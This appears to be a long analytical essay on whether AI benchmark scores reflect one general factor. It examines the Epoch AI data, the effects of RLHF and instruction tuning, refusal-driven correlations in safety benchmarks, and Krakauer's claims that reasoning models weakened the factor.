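Many models on a public leaderboard are closely related. Hardy and colleagues note that they include fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and mergers of a small number of base models. Suppose a leaderboard has 300 versions of just two base models, one of which happens to be better at both law and mathematics. If fine-tuning changes scores little, law and mathematics scores will correlate strongly across the 300 versions, but that correlation will mostly reflect the difference between two base models. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, and their results were much the same with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models. But models with different names can share a base model, so this check can't rule the problem out.

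Different developers also train on much of the same public text. It contains law, chemistry and computer code, so a model trained on more of it gets better at all three, even if learning one doesn't help with the others.

Scores can also correlate because the tests draw on some of the same skills. Suppose each of two test scores is the sum of ten small, independent skills that vary equally across models. If the tests share eight of those skills, the scores correlate at 0.80, even though no skill is general. Ilić and Gignac used three knowledge tests assembled from MMLU, which correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. They acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor, and they note that none of their 12 tests measures spatial ability.

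However, overlap doesn't always produce high correlations. The lowest correlation in their data, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. The sets have only 51 and 41 questions, and short tests give less reliable scores. Test length also helps explain why correlations among AI models exceed those among people, since most AI tests have hundreds or thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, lower than 0.73 but still above the human range.

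### The second component in Epoch AI's data

Developers' choices could also produce a general factor. If companies work on mathematics, coding and everything else at the same time, all the scores rise together. Burnham considers this possibility in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. For models tested at several reasoning settings, he took the best score. He filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the main pattern, because it is based on the assumption that models with similar known scores also have similar missing ones.

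The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest lay between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Burnham compared the size of each component with those found in random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the later ones looked like noise. The largest weights in the second component were as follows.

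| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | A factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics problems | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

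A model has a high value on this component if it does well on agentic tasks, which involve acting over many steps, relative to how it does on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values belonged to Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest belonged to OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

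The low end includes both GPT-4o and o4-mini, of which only o4-mini is a reasoning model, so the component seems to separate developers more than training methods. Its significance is borderline, so the pattern could still be partly due to chance, but later data support the profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models from most generations did better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general index predicted. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics index was within one point of the general index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

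### The deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In his "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work, and the scores still rise together.

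AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, was far better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early language models were closer to what one would expect in the deep world, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks.

Both explanations fit the invented scores from years 1 and 2 exactly, so no analysis of those eight models could distinguish them. Under the deep explanation, one ability raised mathematics and coding by 30 points each, and models within a year differ only in their residuals. Under the contingent explanation, developers raised each skill by 30 points through separate work.

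Suppose that in year 3 developers adopt a new method, train only on mathematics, and raise the average mathematics score by another 30 points, to 85. In the deep world, they could have done this only by raising the common ability, so the average coding score also rises to 85. In the contingent world, the coding score stays at 55. A regression on the eight earlier models predicts a coding score of 80.5 in both cases, which is 4.5 points too low in the deep world and 25.5 points too high in the contingent one.

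The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes. Burnham takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Such data would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. But he adds that training in those environments might also improve other skills.

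He suggests testing the explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions did not appear in training. A strong correlation with the first component would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make weak correlations seem more common than they are.

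Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in the contingent world, as long as developers have the money, data and computing power to work on everything at once. But each improvement would need its own investment. Factor-based forecasts would be least reliable for skills that developers have little reason to train, because those skills could stagnate while the benchmark scores used to predict them kept rising.

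## What instruction tuning and human-feedback training did to the correlations

Instruction tuning and RLHF gave researchers their first chance to see whether the correlations between benchmarks survive a change in training. Both methods start from a finished base model, so researchers can compare the same network before and after. The most visible change is that a tuned model follows directions about length and format and declines some requests.

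How much this training affects benchmark results depends on how testers score the benchmark. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, so a model that only continues the text fails, even if it does well on tests of knowledge. On many multiple-choice tests, the tester only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The model writes nothing, so better formatting helps little and the model cannot refuse.

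OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice questions from exams designed for humans. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores on individual exams did change, but OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. RLHF did bring a large improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The base model had done only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

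Post-training also made GPT-4's calibration much worse on part of MMLU, where the base model had been well calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. This change would show up on a benchmark that grades the probabilities, but not on one that only counts correct answers.

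### Burnell and colleagues' three factors

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early factor analysis of 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. Eight of the models had received instruction tuning. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

| Factor | Correlation with log model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
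|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Larger models did better on all three factors. Instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, but its correlation with comprehension was not statistically significant. The language-modelling tasks mostly measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. Burnell and colleagues consider the negative correlation logical because instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting ordinary text and towards giving useful responses.

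The scores of individual models show a less regular pattern. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00, compared with −0.51 for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 0.45 and 0.47, slightly above the 0.13 of their GPT-3 counterpart. On reasoning, these two scored 3.11 and 3.58, against −0.02 for the counterpart. Reasoning scores hardly changed at the three smaller sizes. Without the two largest models, the correlation between instruction tuning and reasoning in the published scores is only about 0.2.

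The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, although a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples found similar factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* later found that one factor was enough to explain its results. But its benchmarks were all standard measures of intelligence and practical capability, so it doesn't show whether tuning still separates those skills from the ability to predict ordinary text.

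### The alignment tax

Comparing a model with its own tuned version avoids differences in size and pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues called the drop in benchmark scores from such training an "alignment tax". They found drops in reading comprehension, translation, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events. But InstructGPT, their tuned version of GPT-3, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 did.

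Later work found that the tax depends on the model and the method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a 2022 Anthropic study of models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard benchmarks, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of them. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning sharply lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge, and a modified method reduced the drop.

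Most of these studies compare the base model with the final one, so their results combine the effects of both stages. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) isolates the effect of the second stage by comparing a 3-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning with the same model after RLHF.

Tuning can lower scores without altering correlations. If it lowers every model's reading score by the same amount, only the intercept for reading changes. But in the Anthropic result, RLHF lowered small models' scores and raised large models' scores. This widens the gap between them on nearly every test, so correlations across a mix of sizes would tend to rise.

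### Ability and elicitation

A higher score after tuning may mean that the model has gained an ability, or only that the test now elicits one it already had. Researchers can try to separate the two by giving the base model a few worked examples in the prompt to show it what kind of answer to give. If the base model then catches up, the tuning mostly improved elicitation. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models' performance correlated closely with that of base models given such examples, across several model families and sizes. The correlation held even when the prompts were translated into Scottish Gaelic, which both kinds of model handled badly.

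Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* how much the result depends on the test conditions. They tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct. For Llama3-70B, the gap between the tuned and base versions was as follows.

| Test | Condition | Tuned minus base, percentage points |
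|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Eight worked examples | −3.9 |
| GSM8K | No examples | −32.7 |
| Math-500 (harder mathematics) | Standard grading program | +7.2 |
| Math-500 | Alternative grading program | +3.6 |
| MedCalc (clinical calculations) | No examples | −6.8 |

The tuned model solved about 58% of GSM8K problems without examples and 91.5% with them. The network was the same in both cases, so this difference of over 30 points comes entirely from elicitation. Two grading programs also gave different estimates of how much tuning helped on Math-500, because one was more likely to reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

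However, the comparison favours the base models, because their sampling method starts each attempt with a different first token, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Munjal and colleagues leave testing both with the same method to future work. Their MedCalc results for small models also need checking, because two base models from different families, Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B, have identical scores in six of seven categories.

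Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that memorised solution methods no longer work. The tuned Llama3-70B's score fell from 59.8% to 22.2%, and that of the tuned 1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. They see this as support for concerns about memorisation. But the altered problems may simply be harder, so the results would be evidence against tuning only if scores fell more in tuned models than in their base versions.

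Uneven gains from tuning can change how models rank. On Math-500, tuning raised Llama3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2% but Llama3-70B only from 52.6% to 59.8%, so the larger model went from leading by 23.6 points to trailing by 7.4. If small models often gain more on one test than on others, that test's correlation with the rest will fall, even if no model's abilities have changed.

### Refusal as a source of correlation

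Refusal training can also create a separate factor. If one developer trains its models to refuse more requests than another does, those models score higher on every test that rewards refusal. Scores on these tests then correlate because developers chose different levels of refusal, regardless of the models' abilities.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of factor in 192 chat models tested on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance in the models' benchmark-level abilities. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, were between −0.67 and −0.77.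 Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, included capability tests as well. It analysed 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, using item response theory with several dimensions and without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

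The direction of a factor is arbitrary, so the sign of the safety column is reversed in the following selection from Ai2's results to make a positive correlation mean that safer models score higher.

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
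| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ, which developers often use as a safety test, mostly tracks reasoning in this analysis. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, which made a safety dimension easier to find, and Ai2 cautions that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The analysis doesn't compare base and tuned versions, so it can't show how much of the safety dimension comes from tuning.

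WMDP's scoring is enough to produce its negative correlation with reasoning, even without any effect of refusal. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone do harm, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer of them correctly. Ren and colleagues found that this score's correlation with general capability was −0.91 in base models, which have no refusal training, and −0.89 in chat models. If correct answers raised the score, both correlations would be strongly positive.

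Refusals can turn a positive correlation negative on tests that count correct written answers. Suppose three models know 40%, 60% and 80% of the answers on a chemistry test, and their developers have trained them to refuse 0%, 50% and 90% of such questions. If refusals count as wrong and don't depend on whether the model knows the answer, the models score 40%, 30% and 8%. The model that knows the most scores lowest, and the chemistry test now correlates negatively with other tests of knowledge. A forecaster who treated the score as a measure of dangerous knowledge would badly underestimate what the third model could reveal if someone got around its refusals.

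### Correlation matrices for base and chat models

No published study appears to have tested whether the full correlation matrix stays the same when developers tune a matched set of base models. Ren and colleagues come closest, with a correlation matrix for 27 base models and another for 26 chat models, both across 12 capability benchmarks. Every chat model has a base counterpart of the same family and size, though the versions differ slightly in a few pairs.

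The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variance in base models and 70.8% in chat models. If all pairs of benchmarks correlated equally within each group, these shares would imply correlations of 0.76 and 0.68. The general factor looks somewhat weaker after tuning, but still dominant. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found similar components in base and instruction-tuned models, but the first few captured even more of the variance after tuning, with three accounting for about 98.6%. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so neither direction of change is well established.

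Ren and colleagues also measured how closely each benchmark's scores followed a model's capability score, which is the model's value on the first component for its group.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| IFEval | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
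| TruthfulQA, truth of written answers | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |

The change in IFEval's correlation with capability fits the elicitation account. Base models tend to fail at following instructions however capable they are, so capability makes little difference to their scores until tuning teaches them the task. On HarmBench, where refusals earn a higher score, more capable base models did worse because they complied with more harmful requests. Refusal training greatly weakened this relationship. The correlations for the two versions of TruthfulQA moved in opposite directions, although both versions test the same misconceptions.

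Some of these differences could be due to chance. With so few models, the 95% intervals for the MATH correlations are wide and overlap, at roughly 0.68 to 0.93 in base models and 0.30 to 0.81 in chat models. Ren and colleagues describe the differences between the two matrices as noticeable but report no significance test.

Developers also tune their models differently, which can add variation that the base models didn't have. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* found that IFEval and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated negatively after controlling for a general factor shared by all the benchmarks. The paper suggests that some developers may tune for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning, but the structure of the two tests could also explain the negative correlation.

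A decisive study would tune at least a hundred base models from many independent families with the same recipe. It would also include the developers' own tuned versions, to show how much of any change depends on the recipe. It would run the same capability and safety tests on every version, with the same sampling method and graders, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. If the correlation matrices for the base and tuned models differed only when the prompts had no examples, elicitation would be the likely cause.

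To test whether the correlations differ between base and tuned models, the researchers would first standardize each benchmark's scores within each group, so that a general rise in scores didn't count as a change in correlation. They would then randomly swap the "base" and "tuned" labels within pairs thousands of times and check how often the difference was at least as large as the one observed. Separate tests of loadings and intercepts on the original scores would show whether a forecast fitted to the base models still works for the tuned ones.

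## Whether reasoning models changed the factor structure

Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, every model to set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been a reasoning model. If the training of reasoning models changed which abilities correlate, forecasts based on older correlations could be badly wrong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor weakened and changed direction around the time these models arrived. His data contain signs of a weaker factor, but the better-supported ones predate the first reasoning model.

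### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most of the scores come from the developers' own reports, and more than half of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Leaving out GPQA Diamond raises the number to 22. Krakauer divided these 22 models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis of the four remaining benchmarks for each period.

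| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor was strongest when the leading developers were all taking the same approach, training larger networks on more data. It then weakened as they specialised, and a second factor appeared in the last period. He says this factor separates "depth of search", as in MATH and GPQA Diamond, from "breadth of recall", as in MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. But GPQA Diamond was not among the four benchmarks in this analysis, so the period results can't support that part of his description.

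### The last period

The 64% figure comes from four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component's share would average around 60% by chance alone. Krakauer tested most of his other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and repeating the analysis, but he says this test cannot be applied to so few models. He calls the second factor suggestive and says it needs more data.

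Scores were also getting closer to the maximum. The mean score on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% in the period that began in March 2023 to 80% in the one that began in April 2024, and Krakauer estimates that the best MMLU scores level off at 94%. When all the models score close to the maximum, small differences in prompting or grading account for more of the remaining variation, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

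The reported size of the second factor is also wrong. An eigenvalue is the variance a component captures, in units where each standardised benchmark contributes 1, so with four benchmarks the eigenvalues should sum to 4. A common rule counts a component as a factor if its eigenvalue is above 1. Krakauer reports second eigenvalues of 1.24 in the first period and 1.88 in the last. But the first period has only three models, which can differ in only two independent ways, so if the first component captured 79% of the variance, the second must have captured the other 21%. That is an eigenvalue of 0.84, which is below the threshold. In the last period, the first component's 64% is an eigenvalue of 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second.

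A calculation error seems to have inflated the second eigenvalues in the main text. For the two middle periods, the main text gives 0.28 and 0.49, but the appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42. The main-text figures are larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This happens when software divides by n to standardise the scores and then by n − 1 to calculate their covariances. The error is slight in large samples, but it adds 50% with three models and 33% with four. Correcting it lowers the first period's value to about 0.83 and the last period's to 1.41. The last period's value is still above 1, but that isn't unusual with four models, because they produce only three components, whose eigenvalues average 1.33.

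### Timing and direction of the change

The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported because those periods include eight and seven models. When GPQA Diamond is included, the fall is from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this drop to diverging designs, including networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token, specialised training on code, and longer reasoning at answer time. But the later period ended in September 2024, just as OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so reasoning training can hardly explain the fall.

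The lower correlations in the later period may not reflect diverging designs either. Krakauer argues that six months is too short for general progress to inflate the correlations. That applies to the later period, but the earlier one lasted 13 months, and he estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year. The earlier period also includes GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. That wider spread of ability could by itself have raised the correlations.

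Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release, repeating the analysis at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, while the second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because 18 of the 22 models were released before the last period, and four unusual new models could hardly change the result.

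To find when the factor changed, Krakauer tracked how far these shares drifted from their average. He found a significant change point (p = 0.004) in early 2024, more than six months before o1. The significance is doubtful, as he partly acknowledges. Each value uses the same models as the previous one plus one more, so neighbouring values are similar. Shuffling the sequence to test for significance removes that similarity, which makes a slow drift look like an abrupt change.

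Krakauer's other evidence for a break is a change in the direction of the first component. He measured the angle by which its weights turned as he added each model. With four benchmarks, the component never turned more than 0.57 degrees in one step. With five, most steps turned it 1 to 3 degrees, but adding DeepSeek V3 turned it 6.4 degrees. He calls this "the great rotation" and considers it his most consequential result.

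An angle of 6.4 degrees is small. Its cosine, which is Tucker's congruence coefficient for the two sets of weights, is 0.994, well above the usual threshold of 0.95. The turn also depends on a single model, DeepSeek V3, which is an ordinary chat model. When Krakauer removed it from the full sample of 19, the component turned by 5.58 degrees. Removing GPT-4, from March 2023, turned the component by 3.35 degrees, slightly more than removing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (3.16). DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, three months after o1-preview. Adding o1-preview to the sample caused a smaller turn.

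Krakauer suggests that models had begun using tools such as code interpreters for procedural work, which left general ability more closely tied to knowledge. He points to HumanEval, which had about the same weight as the other benchmarks when he analyzed four or five of them, but a weight of only 0.20 when he added MMLU-Pro as a sixth. That comparison changes the set of benchmarks and cuts the sample to nine models, so it doesn't show a change over time. He also notes that these benchmarks were designed for models without tools, so tools are unlikely to have directly caused any change in the scores.

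### Release dates and residual clusters

To check how much of the general factor comes from steady progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed what was left. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other benchmarks in between. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four. All the correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71 on the five benchmarks. A general factor therefore remains after accounting for release date. Since this analysis pools all the periods, it can't show whether the factor changed when reasoning models arrived.

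Krakauer also examined the residuals, the 10% of variation in the original scores that remains after removing the first component. The residuals for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.53. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Correlations between benchmarks from different pairs are mostly negative, such as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He interprets these as trade-offs, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another.

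Removing the first component would produce negative correlations even if that explanation were wrong. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average standardised score. A model's five residuals must then sum to about zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. When the residuals have similar variances, their average correlation must be about −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

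The pairing is more informative than the signs, but a single ability could also produce it. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond. For example, an easy test might have difficulty 0 and a hard one difficulty 4, and three models might have capabilities of 0, 2 and 4. The S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, would give these models the following expected scores.

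| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

A straight line between the weakest and strongest models would put the middle one at 74% on the easy test and 26% on the hard one, but it scores 88% and 12%. Other easy tests would also have positive residuals and other hard tests negative ones, so a straight-line analysis would find two clusters of tests even though the models differ in only one ability.

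Even if the clusters reflect separate abilities, reasoning models didn't create them. In Krakauer's separate analyses of each period, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.13 in the next period. Neither period extended past o1's release, and with seven models in each, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Krakauer's shuffling test found no significant second component in any sample where he could apply it, but this isn't much evidence against one. With 19 models and five benchmarks, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in shuffled data was 1.48. In the real data, the first component accounted for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, so the second eigenvalue could not have exceeded 0.5, and the test would have missed a second ability of that size even if it were real.

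In another passage, Krakauer reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This measure is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals 1 when one component explains all the variance. If the first component explains 90%, as he reports for the final sample, the measure can't exceed about 1.23. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives 1.23 for the same 19 models.

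### One factor across 156 models

A larger and newer sample shows no obvious sign that the factor structure changed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The factor's loadings on the ten benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it involves | Loading |
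|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 0.825 |
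| τ-Bench | Conversations that require tool use | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

Several of these benchmarks date from 2025, so the sample probably includes many reasoning models. However, the paper's account of the factor analysis doesn't say how many, and it treats all 156 models as one population. Pooling reasoning models with other models, like pooling models from different years, can make the factor look stronger than it is in either group. Suppose half the models are reasoning models, and any two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 within each half. If reasoning models score two within-group standard deviations higher on every benchmark, the correlation across the whole sample is 0.75. One factor would then explain 75% of the variance among all the models, but only 50% within each group.

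The choice of benchmarks also matters. Most of the ten test mathematics, programming or multi-step problem solving, and none tests writing quality or image interpretation. The same researchers tested vision separately by giving ten recent reasoning models picture puzzles in which one cell of a grid of patterns is missing. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% of the puzzles and Qwen3-VL-235B, an openly available model, solved 49%, compared with 81% for people.

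With ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. The experiment has no separate group of models without reasoning training, so the correlation may have been weak before that training. The researchers switched reasoning off in four models, which raised their scores on a multiple-choice text version of the puzzles but made no consistent difference on the picture version. However, this tests the use of reasoning at answer time, which could have different effects from reasoning training.

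### Faster growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Even if the correlations held, reasoning models could have changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. It used 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, with the best fit at 8 April 2024. Resampling the models gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change.

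That whole interval comes before the first reasoning models, which seems to rule them out as the cause. But the two lines have to meet, and this can shift the estimated date. If the record had jumped by 3 points on 12 September 2024 and then risen at the faster rate, the faster line would cross the slower one in early April when extended backwards. The actual jump was probably larger, since Epoch AI's later figures put o1-mini at 136.6 on that day, 6.6 points above the previous record.

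One data point may also have moved the estimate earlier. The data behind the April date give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI's later table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If the first analysis combined the September score with the May release date, it dated a record score about four months too early.

A direct comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models fits the later date better. Epoch AI calculates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Their best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then, o1 had reached 142.7.

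Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the same split on four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures (the general index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's task-length estimates), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't clearly favour a sudden break over gradual acceleration.

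A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have prepared models for WeirdML's restrictive format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The data also include only about a year of models from before the shift, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Its findings may therefore not extend to other kinds of task. The general index can't show whether they do, because it gives each model a single capability score. For example, a model might perform at a level of 150 on mathematics and code but 140 on everything else. If six of its ten benchmarks test mathematics or code, and all ten are equally informative, its index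 is about 146, the same as for a model that performs at 146 on everything. If only four do, its index is about 144.

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same pretrained network as V3. Epoch AI gives V3 an overall score of 133.1 and R1 a score of 139.7, with credible intervals that do not overlap. Because the two models share their pretraining, the 6.6-point difference must come from later training or from the longer reasoning that R1 does before it answers. But a gain on all kinds of task could produce these scores, and so could a larger gain limited to mathematics and code.

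Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates a model's capability from one domain's benchmarks alone, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the general index and 167 on software engineering. Astra's mathematics score is 4 points above its general score, which equals between three and four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

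Gaps like these reveal differences between developers better than they reveal a change that affects every new model. Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulties and slopes from old and new models together. If reasoning training raised mathematics more than other skills in all of the new models, the fit could account for part of the extra gain by making the slopes of the mathematics benchmarks steeper, which would make the gap between the mathematics index and the general one look too small. Estimating the difficulties and slopes only from models released before September 2024, then applying them to reasoning models, would avoid this. A gain limited to mathematics and code would appear as a gap between domains if the later models had enough scores on the old benchmarks that were well below the maximum.

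## How far training on mathematics and code carries over to other skills

Training one model and measuring many of its skills before and after gives better evidence of cause than correlations across models do. Differences in size, release date and developers' priorities can make scores correlate even if training one skill does nothing for another. In a controlled experiment, only the added training differs, so if a model given extra training only on mathematics then does better or worse at law by more than chance would allow, that training must be the cause. If the "deep" explanation of the general factor is right, law should improve along with mathematics.

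### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

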